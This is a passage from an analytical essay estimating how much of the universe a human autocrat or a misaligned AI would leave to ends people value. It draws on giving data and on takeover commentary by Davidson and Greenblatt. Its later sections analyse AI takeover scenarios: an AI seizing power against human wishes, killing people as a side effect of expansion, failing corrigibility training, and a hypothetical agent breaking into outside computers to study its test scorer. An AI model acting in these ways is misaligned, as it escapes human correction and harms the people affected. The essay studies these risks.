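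Selfish wants that don't fade at all are a greater threat to the hopeful view. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone might coherently want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to himself. The clearest way for a ruler to use up a universe is to copy himself, because if computers can simulate his mind, the number of copies grows with the matter and energy available to run them. A ruler who counts each copy's pleasure as his own will find the last galaxy as useful as the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention people who want bigger monuments than a rival has, but this seems less of a worry with a sole ruler, who has no rivals left.

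Even a weak desire of this kind could determine the outcome. If the second ruler also took a small, steady pleasure in owning things, his utility might be $\ln x + 0.002x + 0.001y$. He would then keep every galaxy, because each is worth at least 0.002 to him if he keeps it and only 0.001 if he gives it away. With any fortune that exists today, the last two terms would be far too small to affect what he did, so neither he nor anyone watching him could tell which was larger.

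Galaxies devoted to the ruler might still have some value. Shrines would contain no happiness, but a galaxy full of happy copies of the ruler would get some credit from an evaluator who values happiness regardless of whose it is. That credit would probably be much less than for the best use of the same matter.

### What people give away now

In a summary of Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill wrote that billionaires give barely a larger fraction of their wealth to charity than the middle class does. He and Moorhouse made a rough calculation of billionaires' giving for *Better Futures*, the Forethought series that includes the essay. People with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. If billionaires give in proportion to their wealth, they give $40–50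 billion a year, which is around 6% of their income, assuming a 5% return on their $16 trillion.

Tax records show a higher figure for Americans. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns. In 2018–20, roughly the top 400 gave 11.4% of their income to charity each year, the top 100 gave 12.8%, and the whole population gave 1.5%. Income here includes the owners' share of business profits, even if the businesses didn't pay them out. The top 400 gave 0.6% of their wealth each year, and the whole population gave 0.3%.

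The economist David Splinter disputes that income measure in a comment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025), partly because he thinks it double-counts some capital income. Correcting for that alone would lower measured income and so raise the share given.

These records weaken the claim that giving doesn't rise with wealth. The top 400 are more than 10,000 times as rich as the average household, and they give nearly eight times as large a share of their income and twice as large a share of their wealth. If the income trend continued, someone a few tens of thousands of times richer than they are would give everything away. But two data points are a poor basis for a trend, and the pattern among ordinary households seems to be the opposite. Live Science's *Are Wealthy People More Giving?* cites research suggesting that lower-income households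 give a larger share of their income than higher-income ones.

Billionaires also reinvest most of what they earn. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that charity makes up 20–50% of what billionaires spend, and this share may be the better guide to how much an autocrat would give, because saving only postpones the decision about what to do with a galaxy. But billionaires eventually die and have to leave their money to someone, and they get tax deductions and public goodwill for their gifts. An autocrat who expected to live indefinitely would have none of these reasons to give.

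*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* describes an experiment in which two wealthy donors gave 200 people $10,000 each. The recipients lived in seven countries, including Kenya, Indonesia, Canada and the United States. On average, they spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 on donations to charity. Half of them had to post their spending on Twitter and half had to keep it private, and the two groups were about equally generous. That is encouraging, since an absolute ruler has no reputation to protect. But according to Big Think, the participants had answered an advertisement on the social media channels of TED, the conference organisation. They also had to spend all the money within three months, while a ruler would have no deadline.

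People seem to give away a smaller fraction of larger sums. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021), Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues had people commit part of a possible lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. The prize was €5, €100 or €1,000, with about 170 people at each level. The amount promised rose with the prize, but the fraction fell, and promises to give away everything, which some people made at low stakes, disappeared. When the prize was €1,000, roughly a month's pay for people their age, participants still promised about 20%. This looks a little like the behavior of the fourth ruler, whose generosity fades faster than his selfishness.

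Respondents to a survey described in *Altruism and the Link to Pro-social Pandemic Behavior* said they would donate an average of 11.7% of an unexpected €1,000. The median was 5%, and almost a third said they would give nothing. The money was hypothetical, so if anything these answers probably overstate what people would give. The gap between the mean and the median matters because an autocrat is a single person, and most people in this group would give less than the average, which a few very generous respondents raise.

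Most of these figures for charitable giving are between 5% and 20%. If people give the same share however much they have, that is a reasonable range for what an ordinary person would give away as absolute ruler. It's much harder to say whether the share would stay the same. The experiments go up to $10,000 and the tax records go up to fortunes averaging about $20 billion, but all the wealth on Earth is a tiny part of what a single star could provide. Over a range that wide, someone could go from giving nothing to giving almost everything, or the reverse, without any change in what they want.

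### Whether a ruler would care about distant galaxies

All the evidence on giving concerns things the giver could have used, but most of the reachable universe is so far away that an autocrat might have no personal use for it. One commenter on Davidson's note argued that power-seeking people can have terrible aims for their surroundings but rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies. On this view, the places the ruler sees would be bad, the places he can easily communicate with would be somewhat better, and most of the universe would be pretty good. The commenter thought that ruining all of it would require a philosophical disposition, which is uncommon in people who seek that kind of power.

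Another commenter thought this was obviously wrong, because most people have political beliefs about how others should live, and some of those beliefs are ugly. A perfectly selfish ruler, the commenter argued, wouldn't leave free people in distant galaxies either, because they would use up matter that he could store. He would send out self-copying probes to convert everything he could reach into whatever form preserves energy best, so that he could live for as long as physics allows.

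The expansion of space weakens the hoarding argument. The event horizon is the limit for a one-way trip. A round trip has to fit both journeys into the same distance, so even at the speed of light, the ruler can get something back only from galaxies within half that distance. That is an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. Nothing from the other 17.5 billion could help keep him alive unless he moved there and gave up most of what he left behind.

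This limit doesn't apply to copies or ideologies, because a ruler who wants copies of himself or one religion everywhere can send out probes with instructions and never needs to hear back. By Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate, the launches take so few resources that even a mild preference would justify them. Ideology therefore seems the more serious objection. Whether it lowers the valued share depends on the ideology, since many other people would value the spread of a popular faith.

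A ruler who doesn't care about distant galaxies won't necessarily let others have them. People would need his permission to leave, and he might refuse for fear that they would come back stronger. Settlers beyond the halfway distance could never return to threaten him, but he couldn't be sure they would go that far. If he felt safe enough to let them go, though, he would give up almost nothing he values, so very little goodwill would be enough. Everyone else would therefore do much better under a truly indifferent ruler than under one who had even a faint wish for more shrines.

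In the same comments, Barnett and a commenter also discussed whether an autocrat would want other people around. The commenter thought that most human wants beyond the physical ones are for something from other people, such as love or having everyone cower in fear. Barnett replied that AI companions could be funnier, kinder and more attractive than any human, so an uncaring dictator might replace people. Even if Barnett is wrong, a ruler's need for company would give him a reason to keep only as many people as would satisfy it, and no reason to hand over galaxies to them.

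### The kind of person who seizes power

The figures on giving come from ordinary people, lottery players and business owners, and someone who takes over the world would probably be none of these. Davidson expects such a person to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, a readiness to manipulate people and a lack of empathy. But he adds that people like this often behave badly because they gain from it. A ruler with secure control and abundant resources has less reason to mistreat others, so he might behave better than he did while seeking power. Davidson gives no data for either point.

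An autocrat's security probably improves the treatment of people on Earth more than it raises the valued share. A ruler with nothing to gain from mistreating people may still have no reason to give them galaxies. Security can also remove reasons for kindness. Barnett noted that most conquerors had practical reasons to get along with others, and that even Hitler protected his inner circle because he needed their cooperation. An autocrat whose machines do all the work needs nobody's cooperation, so his behaviour would depend on his own tastes, which in some people include sadism and revenge.

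How much selection lowers the share depends on how the ruler weighs his own wants against his concern for others. If he divides resources in fixed proportions, halving his concern for others halves the share. If he is like the second ruler, his concern can fall a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.00001, and he still keeps only 100,000 galaxies. Selection could lower the share a lot if it favours people who don't care about others at all, or whose selfish wants have no limit. Narcissism seems likely to make both more common, since a narcissist might want, for example, a billion shrines.

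It's therefore better to estimate the odds of each kind of ruler than to settle on one share. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary person has a 30% chance of being like the second ruler, a 50% chance of being like the first and a 20% chance of giving nothing. The average share is then 32.5%, and 30 points of that come from rulers like the second. If selection changed the odds to 10%, 40% and 50%, the average would be 12%. Evidence about whether people give 5% or 10% of their income would hardly affect either result.

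The expected character of a human autocrat also depends on how they gain power. Another commenter on Davidson's note was particularly worried about people who break into a company or a government to steal an advanced AI system. People willing and able to do that seem likely to have worse character than whoever controlled the system legitimately. On this view, better protection against theft would improve the expected character of a human ruler as well as make a takeover less likely.

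Rulers might also change after they take power. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many people who read drafts of their essay thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly great future, because superintelligent advice would help the dictator work out what is valuable and come to want it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this, partly because politicians tend to choose advisers who already agree with them, and a dictator could do the same. Many people also wouldn't act on the conclusions of long reflection even if they knew them. For example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that long ethical reflection would persuade them to spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present.

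### What changes when several people rule

Sharing power can raise the valued share even if nobody becomes less selfish. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) explains why, using an example in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can spend their galaxy on simulations of themselves or on something everyone values, such as a civilisation of happy people. They value a galaxy of the shared good a thousandth as much as a galaxy of their own simulations, and don't value other people's simulations at all.

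If each person acts alone, they all choose simulations and get one unit of value each. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each person benefits from a million galaxies of it and values each galaxy at a thousandth of a unit. Everyone then gets 1,000 units, which is a thousand times better by their own standards. Economists call something a public good if everyone can benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. Here the benefit is moral, because people just want the civilisation to exist.

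These owners have the same utility function as the third ruler, who gives nothing. Under the agreement, the world gets a million galaxies of the shared good for each galaxy an owner gives up, but it would get only one for each galaxy the ruler gave up. A sole ruler can't make such an agreement because the people he rules have no galaxies to offer in return.

Ten rulers would do no better than one in this case. An agreement among $N$ people benefits them only if $N$ times the weight they put on the shared good is more than 1, so with a weight of 0.001 it takes more than 1,000 people. If ten rulers split the universe equally, each keeps 2 billion galaxies and gets 2 billion units. If they all gave everything to the shared good, each would get only 20 million, a hundredth as much. They would agree to this only if they valued the shared good more than a tenth as much as their own simulations.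 Forethought thinks people may well value selfish goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, in which case an agreement would need far more owners than any ruling clique has.

A group's outcome also depends on its members' utility curves. The table applies the four earlier formulas to groups whose members divide the universe equally, assuming they all want the same shared good. $y$ is now the total that all members give.

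| Utility of each ruler | One ruler | Ten, no agreement | Ten, with agreement | A million, with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.95 \ln x + 0.05 \ln y$ | 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
| $\ln x + 0.001y$ | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| $x + 0.001y$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| $x + 1{,}000 \ln y$ | 5 in 100 million | 5 in 100 million | 5 in 10 million | 5% |

The top row shows that a group can give less to the shared good than a single autocrat. Each of the ten is just as pleased when somebody else funds it, so each leaves most of the giving to the others, and the total falls from 5% to about 0.5%. Forethought also finds, for a wider class of curves that flatten, that a dictator funds more of the shared good than many people who can't coordinate, but less than many people who can. If selfish wants stop at a fixed amount, a dictator can give more than even a coordinated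 group, because only one person's wants have to be met first.

The top row would be 5% throughout if people gave a fixed fraction of what they owned, regardless of how much others gave or how much good their giving did. Forethought thinks this is roughly how most people behave today. People who learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought rarely shift much more of their spending to it. If rulers behaved this way, the number of rulers wouldn't affect the share.

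Ten rulers might find it fairly easy to agree. They could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone joins, so nobody can rely on the others to pay. Forethought considers such contracts too fragile for large populations, since one refusal out of a million would void the contract, and it prefers a government that taxes people to fund what they vote for. A refusal is less likely among ten rulers who know each other well. The harder problem for them is that even a successful agreement multiplies each gift only tenfold.

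Forethought describes how a sole ruler could get the benefits of an agreement through evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is big enough, it probably contains many other decision-makers who reason much as the ruler does. He can't influence them, but his choices are evidence about theirs. If he funds something they all value, many of them have probably done the same, and he may treat that as a reason to fund it. In principle this could multiply the effect of a gift far more than a million owners could. It works only for a ruler who accepts this unusual theory of choice and believes that distant beings share some of his values, so it seems unwise to count on it.

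Dividing power among a group also lowers the risk that others get nothing. Suppose each possible ruler has a 10% chance of being like the second ruler and would otherwise give nothing. The average share is then 10% whether one person holds the whole universe or ten people hold a tenth each. But a sole ruler has a 90% chance of leaving others nothing, while for a group of ten the chance is only 35% if their characters are independent. People who seize power together have probably chosen each other for similar qualities, so the group's real chance is likely higher than 35%.

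## Estimating the share under a misaligned AI

Like an autocrat, a misaligned AI would divide resources according to its own utility curve. But there are no tax records or charity experiments to show what an AI does with its own wealth, so any estimate of its valued share has to start from the aims that training is likely to produce. An AI's aims here are the outcomes its choices would bring about if nobody could stop it, whether or not it has feelings about them.

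### Three kinds of motive

A misaligned AI might be indifferent to everything people value, it might care very slightly about humans, or its aims might overlap substantially with human values.

Training produces an indifferent AI if it instills no concern for people that would last after they lost power. This is plausible because training rewards what a system does, and an AI may treat people well only because it is rewarded for doing so. After a takeover, it would no longer have that reason. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that an indifferent AI with total power and no outside incentives would kill everyone as a by-product of industry, for example by boiling the oceans.

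Training could leave a misaligned AI with a very small concern for humans, as one minor aim among many. Humans spend a little on protecting animals that have no power over them, although evolution was not a deliberate attempt to make them do so. AI developers at least try to make their systems care about people. But "concern for humans" could mean many things. The AI might want people to be alive, to get whatever they ask for, or just to look happy, and some of these aims would leave people in a state they would hate.

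The overlap would be substantial only if, in training, the AI had learned much of what its developers think is good but had not learned to leave them in charge.

Which of the three describes an AI doesn't by itself determine the share. In the table, $x$ is the number of galaxies the AI uses for its own ends, and $y$ is the number it devotes to ends that other people value. As with the autocrats, the formulas are only illustrations.

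| AI's utility | Galaxies for other people's ends | Valued share |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | none | 0 |
| $x$, plus a fixed bonus if people survive | one solar system at most | 5 parts in $10^{22}$ |
| $0.999 \ln x + 0.001 \ln y$ | 20 million | 0.1% |
| $\ln x + 10^{-9}y$ | 19 billion | 95% |
| $x + 0.9y$ | none | 0 |

The AI in the bottom row gives nothing to other people's ends, even though it cares about them nine-tenths as much as its own. The AI with the 95% share puts a weight of only a billionth on them, but extra resources add less and less to its own aims, so it eventually prefers to use additional galaxies for other people's ends.

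### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt thinks sparing people would mainly delay the AI, since it would have to expand its industry a little more carefully. He guesses that keeping people physically alive would slow the expansion by less than a month, and he thinks the delay would very likely be under a year. With a delay that short, the AI would lose well under a billionth of its long-run resources.

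At Ord's rate of about three galaxies lost per year, a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy, or about one part in 80 billion of the total.

An AI could spare people with an even smaller share of resources. Keeping them alive in shelters would take less than preserving the Earth's environment, though Greenblatt thinks even preserving the environment would probably take under a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as "uploads", or digital copies of their minds, would take the least, perhaps a trillionth by his estimate. He counts an upload as a survivor only if the person would agree, on reflection, to be uploaded.

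Greenblatt guesses that there's an 85% chance of the AI having at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because it cares or because somebody else would pay it to. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough, which leaves a chance of about 70% that it exists and suffices. It might not suffice for three reasons:

- The AI could be impatient, so that a month's delay costs it far more than the galaxies lost.
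- Several AIs could be racing each other for territory, with no way to agree that all of them will slow down.
- The AI might never get around to it. People and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities that have nothing to do with their main work, even when it would be cheap.

He also gives a 30% chance of a motivation above 1/1000, which would probably overcome these obstacles. Allowing for this, he estimates about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people and a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Some AIs might also kill people to win or keep power, and a few might want people dead as an end in itself. Including those cases, he expects about half of all living people to die in an AI takeover, with a 25% chance of extinction.

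A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that a misaligned AI would care even slightly about humans at 10–15% at most. The reader gave about 1% to preferences left over from training, 1% to bargains with humans in other branches of the quantum multiverse who had solved alignment, and 5–10% to dealings with aliens. The training figure matters most here, and it was low because the reader thought a lot has to go right for an AI to care about people in a way they would recognise, and that if that much had gone right, there would have been no takeover. The reader expected that an AI that took over with some trace of its human-related training would nearly always want something like crude simulated humans who praise its work all day.

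The reader also gave an example of an AI that cares a little about humans. It loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills, gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself, and gains 10 for each star it gives to humans. It would lose 8 billion units by killing all 8 billion people, which is far more than it would gain from the solar system but far less than it would gain from the reachable universe. The reader concluded that the AI would slow its expansion to spare everyone, but would give them nothing beyond what they need to live.

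The second half of that conclusion is right, but the arithmetic doesn't support the first. Eight billion units is the value of 8 million stars, and a month's delay loses about 25 billion stars, so this AI would accept a delay of about 15 minutes. To accept a month, it would have to value each person's life at three stars. To give up a trillionth of its resources to keep everyone as uploads, it would have to value each life at a quarter of a star.

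One 80-billionth of everything would give each person three stars. The concern for humans that an AI would need to leave them this much sounds negligible when the share is described as a fraction and generous when it is described in stars, which may be part of why people's guesses about it differ so much. Neither description is evidence of how likely training is to produce that concern.

### What spared people would control

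Even if the AI spares everyone, most of the resources it gives up to do so don't go to them. People might end up with one planet, or a building full of computers. If the AI delays its expansion by a month, a quarter of a galaxy moves out of reach and nobody gets it. In the formula $x = r \times s \times q$, the delay slightly lowers $r$, the fraction of the universe reached, without raising $s$, the valued share.

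For the same reason, an AI with a motivation of 1/1000 to spare people won't necessarily give them 1/1000 of its resources. That is the most it would give up, and it would give up only as much as sparing them requires. Someone who would give $1,000 for a glass of water in the desert still pays a dollar for it in a shop. If the AI only wants people to survive, a stronger motivation makes their survival more certain but gives them no extra territory. If it divides its resources in proportion to its concerns, as in the table's third row, the same 1/1000 gives other people's ends 20 million galaxies.

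An AI that cared how well people's lives went, and not just whether they lived, might give them more than a planet. People could do a lot with a second star, and the AI would lose almost nothing by giving it to them. But the AI would give this much only if its generosity kept growing with the amount people could use, and a concern for people that training produced by accident need not grow that way.

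A linear evaluator places almost no value on survival in one solar system, but an evaluator who puts a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes values it more. The gap between Greenblatt's 85% and the reader's 10–15% therefore hardly affects a linear evaluator's estimate, however much it matters to the people alive at the time.

### Trade as another source of a share

An AI that doesn't care about people might still leave them some resources as part of a deal. Such deals are possible because a party with diminishing returns to resources gets most of what it wants from a small share, and a party with linear returns loses little by giving up that share.

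Suppose that humans and an AI each have a 50% chance of ending up with all 20 billion galaxies. The humans' satisfaction levels off at around 1,000 galaxies, while the AI's grows linearly. They agree in advance that if the AI wins, it will leave 1,000 galaxies to the humans, and if the humans win, they will leave 1%, or 200 million galaxies, to the AI. The agreement raises the number of galaxies the AI can expect from 10 billion to almost 10.1 billion. The humans now get nearly everything they want whoever wins, instead of half the time.

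*All About Concave and Convex Agents* is an online introduction to how such parties differ. A concave agent values each extra unit of resources less the more it already has, so it dislikes risk. A convex agent values each extra unit more, so it seeks risk. In the essay's example, two friends are equally likely to receive 10 gold pieces each or 40 each. Amicus is concave and Vespasian is convex. They agree that Vespasian will give Amicus some gold if they receive 10 each, and Amicus will give Vespasian the same amount if they receive 40 each.

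Suppose Amicus's utility is the square root of his gold, Vespasian's is the square of his, and the transfer is 5 pieces. Amicus's expected utility rises from 4.74 to 4.89 and Vespasian's from 850 to 1,025, though the total amount of gold hasn't changed.

This works for a mildly convex agent, but an exponential one is much harder to deal with. The essay describes an AI whose utility doubles with every unit of resources it gains. It owns the whole world except one house, whose owner has a bomb that would destroy the reachable universe. An attack on the house has a 1 in 80 billion chance of success. If the house is worth 40 more units, taking it would multiply the AI's utility by about a trillion, so the AI attacks and almost certainly loses everything. A commenter pointed out that the owner could have offered the AI a better bet, in which it has a 1 in 7 billion chance of winning the house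 and shuts itself down if it loses. That requires each side to trust the other to honor the bet.

Another commenter thought powerful AIs with convex aims would be very rare, because they would keep gambling until they had nothing left. Whether training tends to produce concave or convex aims is an open question. Any agent does its best projects first, so its returns should normally diminish, which favors concave aims. But developers may reward later, smaller improvements more heavily to keep a system learning, and the essay suggests this could favor convex ones.

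Forethought gives a friendlier example: most people want a common-sense utopia, and a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other galaxies, both would get very nearly the best future they could imagine. Groups can also gain from trade if they want different places or differ in how patient they are. Forethought has suggested a similar division for a planned handover to AIs that pursue the good. Current human values would govern nearby space, and distant regions would go to whatever produces the most value.

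After a hostile takeover, however, humans have nothing left to offer the AI. They could hand over the galaxies they promised it only if they had won. An AI that has already won has no reason to keep its side of the agreement unless something binds it, such as an earlier commitment it can't break or a theory of choice on which keeping such bargains is rational.

Greenblatt also mentions payment from aliens whom the AI meets later, and through "acausal" trade, in which parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because they expect the other to do the same. He thinks it would be enough if a tiny fraction of such parties spent a fair amount on saving humans. The reader objected that an alien who simply likes happy beings can create a trillion of them at home, so only aliens who would regret the loss of humans in particular have a reason to pay. The reader also didn't expect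 much from humans who had survived in other branches, because they would probably be too few to have much to bargain with.

Deals of this kind probably lead to human survival more often than to humans getting a large share of resources. A trading partner who wants humans to exist would bargain for their survival, and the AI has no reason to give humans more than the partner asked for.

Trade also helps much less if both parties value resources linearly. Forethought thinks gains are unlikely in that case unless the same resources can serve both parties at once, for example in a society that is both very happy and very wise. Two parties with similar interests can have less to trade than two with different ones. For example, people who worship rival gods want the same temples, but an environmentalist can trade with either group by giving up the temples and keeping the forest. A linear evaluator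 who hopes to get half the universe from a linear AI therefore can't expect to get it by giving up little in return. Forethought adds that some parties may prefer to make threats.

### What a takeover implies about an AI's values

The best case for a large share comes from Davidson, who argues that an AI could seize power and still have fairly good values. Developers try to train AIs to be corrigible, meaning willing to accept human control and correction, and to have good values, such as honesty and care for people. A takeover shows that the training for corrigibility failed, but it is weaker evidence that the training for values failed too.

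The share of uncorrigible AIs that have good values depends on whether corrigibility and good values fail for the same reasons. Suppose developers train 100 AIs, and corrigibility fails in 20 and good values fail in 40. If the failures are unrelated, 12 of the 20 uncorrigible AIs have good values. If whatever makes corrigibility fail always makes good values fail too, none do. Davidson expects something in between, because corrigibility may be unnatural for a capable agent in a way that caring about people isn't. Greenblatt's reader expected a share much closer to zero, assuming that an AI that truly cared about humans wouldn't have taken over.

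Davidson first considered a different picture, in which an AI seizes power if its values are bad enough. He expected AI values to be better than human ones on average but also much more uncertain, so the AIs bad enough to take over could be worse than the humans bad enough to do so. He then decided this picture was misleading, because any agent that cares about outcomes has a reason to want power, even if it wants good outcomes. Respect for law, property and other people's freedom is usually what holds such an agent back.

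That seems right but incomplete. An AI that takes control from everyone against their wishes also lacks the respect for self-government that most people value, and an evaluator who shares that value would count this against it. However, a commenter on Davidson's note argued that if better safety work would have prevented the takeover, the developers probably came close to aligning the AI, so it is more likely than a typical misaligned AI to have kept some human values.

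His other reason for optimism is how developers train AIs. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness, and ordinary life still does. Developers at least try to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch an AI far more closely than anyone can watch a child. He also doubts that an AI would end up with completely alien aims, since he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AIs pick up.

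Commenters on Davidson's note disputed that last step. One pointed out that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, routinely acquire goals their trainers never intended. In one case, a network meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Another commenter replied that this is a different issue, because a goal can be easy to describe in human terms without being the one the trainers wanted.

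The reply supports Davidson's claim about concepts but not his optimism about the share. A measuring ruler is as human a concept as a tumour, but a universe full of such rulers would be worthless to almost everyone. The first commenter also suspected, without strong evidence, that the mistaken goals of more complex systems would be harder to recognise. The commenter who replied also cited attempts to explain the parts of a network in plain language. When researchers replace a part with something that does what the explanation describes, the resulting network often doesn't work, which suggests that its concepts don't match ours as neatly as Davidson hopes.

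A second criticism concerned how developers would train AIs. Davidson wrote in early 2025 with chat assistants in mind, but one commenter expected later systems to get much more reinforcement learning based purely on outcomes. The commenter thought this would make takeover more likely and would give an AI that took over worse values. Another replied that developers can still control an AI's values by controlling its data. A third doubted that human overseers could detect selfishness in a system far more capable than they are. Davidson hoped that trusted AIs at around human level could help check the next ones.

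Davidson had raised much of this himself. He expected a large share of future training to be on tasks like programming and running experiments, scored by software. Such training could give an AI a drive to make progress every minute, to use resources efficiently, or to avoid anything the task doesn't strictly need. An AI that pursued these drives across billions of galaxies might leave little of value to anyone, even though none of them is cruel. He still thought the AI would probably keep other drives from its training in helpfulness and honesty, and would create a lot of value while wasting large parts of the future.

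How much of the universe a misaligned AI's kind drive would receive depends on how the AI combines its drives. If each drive gets resources in proportion to its influence, a kind drive with a tenth of the influence gets a tenth of the universe. But if the AI maximizes the sum of its drives' satisfaction, each linear in resources, and a drive for efficiency yields slightly more satisfaction per galaxy, the kind drive gets nothing. Training an AI to be kinder might therefore not be enough, and human-friendly training might also have to affect how the AI resolves conflicts between its drives.

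The drives could also differ between jobs. Davidson expects an AI counsellor to get more training in kindness than an AI that manages a factory. He suggests that developers could train programming agents in a simulated company, where the agents deal with colleagues and customers and people sometimes assess their behaviour. If that worked, an agent would be less likely to take over, and would do more good if it did take over.

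### What current models do

Some evidence from 2025 points towards language models having decent values. Commenters on Davidson's note discussed tests of how generously the models act in simulated social situations. One guessed that Anthropic's Claude was probably more altruistic and cooperative than the median Western adult, and that most other models were about the same as people or a bit worse. The same commenter warned that the models had nothing at stake, because they couldn't keep the money and would have had no use for it.

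Another commenter asked a version of Claude whether a more powerful successor would be willing to serve as a guardian of humanity for a limited term. It answered that it would be extremely hesitant to take power directly and would work to make itself unnecessary. Developers train models to give answers people approve of, so an AI with quite different aims could have given the same reassuring answer.

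Automated tasks could bring out more troubling behavior. Suppose an AI agent taking a cybersecurity test broke into an outside company's computers, mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. That would look more like the drives Davidson feared from automated tasks than like kindness or malice, because the agent would be seriously harming people in pursuit of an aim that had nothing to do with them.

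We can't infer a share of cosmic resources from the break-in, because it would look the same under goals that imply very different shares. The agent may have wanted to understand the scorer only to get a higher score, and might lose interest once the test ended. Or it may have valued that understanding for its own sake. Even then, an AI might quickly learn everything about the scorer and have no use for galaxies, or it might turn every galaxy into computers to become slightly more certain of its score.

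Human autocrats raise the same problem, since a desire too weak to notice at today's scale can determine what happens to a universe. The problem is worse with AIs because nobody can be sure that the system that takes over will resemble the ones people have tested, and it may be able to change its own aims once nobody can stop it. A person who gives 10% to charity today will at least have the same brain after taking power. The tests are still useful for choosing between training methods, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the share would be 0%, 10% or 90%.

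### Whether the AI's own activity could be valuable

So far the AI's own projects have counted for nothing, but they might include minds whose lives an evaluator considers good. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers this possibility in his essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* summarises his main claims. The most important is that an AI could be able to suffer, and so deserve moral concern, without having preferences that would make it a good successor to humanity, or the reverse.

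A conscious AI might have aims that nobody else values. People would have reasons not to mistreat it, but no reason to give it control of the universe. Its own happiness would give a future it controlled some value. But if it didn't care about creating happy minds, it would create them only by accident or because they were useful, and it would have no reason to make their lives especially good.

Christiano thinks people are too quick to compare AIs to children. Parents expect their children to grow up different from them and still wish them well. He thinks a powerful corporation is at least as good a comparison. A corporation that spread through space, pursuing some goal descended from profit, might do something worthwhile, but there's no particular reason to expect it.

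Christiano isn't equally pessimistic about every unaligned AI. In his thought experiment, programmers simulate a planet until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, and then offer it control of the real world. Nobody has aligned these beings with human wishes, but they might have friendships, art and moral arguments of their own. He suggests using a version of the Golden Rule to decide whether to let them out, by asking whether they would do the same for a civilisation in their position. A society that passed this test might be a good successor, though its preferences would differ from ours.

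Today's AI training doesn't resemble that experiment. AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which the simulated beings would never see, but unlike those beings, AIs don't grow up in a society that has to live with its own choices. It isn't obvious which origin would produce more of what people value.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that low estimates often rest on a stereotype. People picture a paperclip maximiser, which turns everything into paperclips, and assume that real unaligned AIs would have similarly random preferences unless developers made extraordinary efforts. The essay relies partly on a Twitter poll, which is weak evidence of why people hold their beliefs, but the criticism seems fair. A system trained on human language and human approval isn't a random draw from all possible minds, though its aims could still turn out to have no value.

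If the AI's own activity has value, it can outweigh everything the AI leaves to humans. Suppose the AI fills the whole reachable universe with minds, and an evaluator judges the result a thousandth as good as the best use of the same resources. Then $r$ and $s$ are both 1 and $q$ is 0.001, so the share of resources used well is 0.001. That is about $2 \times 10^{18}$ times as much as one perfectly run solar system. A linear evaluator should therefore put far more effort into estimating whether the AI's projects would contain anything good than whether it would spare the Earth. The projects could also be worse than nothing if the minds suffer.

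The estimate can then combine the three kinds of AI, as it did for different kinds of autocrat. Suppose an AI that takes over has a 60% chance of being indifferent, a 30% chance of having a very small concern that extends only to human survival, and a 10% chance of having aims that overlap enough for it to devote 20% of resources to ends others value. If the indifferent AI's own activity is worthless, the average share is 2%, and almost all of it comes from the 10% chance of overlap. Doubling that chance at the expense of indifference therefore doubles the average, while doubling the chance of a very small concern changes it by less than one part in $10^{19}$.

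## Turning shares into value

The evaluator's value curve converts each ruler's valued share into a value for the whole future. This conversion is easy, and people are more likely to go wrong afterwards, by comparing the two values in a way that doesn't fit the decision or by using an average share when the calculation needs the whole range of possible shares.

### Three futures on three curves

Suppose a human autocrat would leave 5% of the reachable universe to ends that other people value, and a misaligned AI would leave one billionth. In a third future, an AI takes everything except one star system. These shares are illustrative and deliberately far apart. Suppose also that each ruler reaches the whole reachable universe, and that the people who receive a share use it perfectly.

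Let $N$ be the number of star systems within reach, $2 \times 10^{21}$, and let $n$ be the number well used. The three curves are:

$$\text{linear: } \frac{n}{N} \qquad \text{logarithmic: } \frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln(1+N)} \qquad \text{saturating: } \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The logarithmic curve is the earlier one that bends at one solar system. The saturating curve is a simple way to model a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes. It reaches half its ceiling at one star system, so it gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.5 instead of the 0.8 used before.

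| Future | Star systems well used | Linear | Logarithmic | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat leaves 5% | $10^{20}$ | 0.05 | 0.94 | about 1 |
| AI leaves one billionth | $2 \times 10^{12}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 0.58 | about 1 |
| AI spares one star system | 1 | $5 \times 10^{-22}$ | 0.014 | 0.5 |

The values in the linear column are the same as the shares. A linear evaluator would consider both the second and third futures almost total losses, even though one contains two trillion times as many flourishing star systems as the other.

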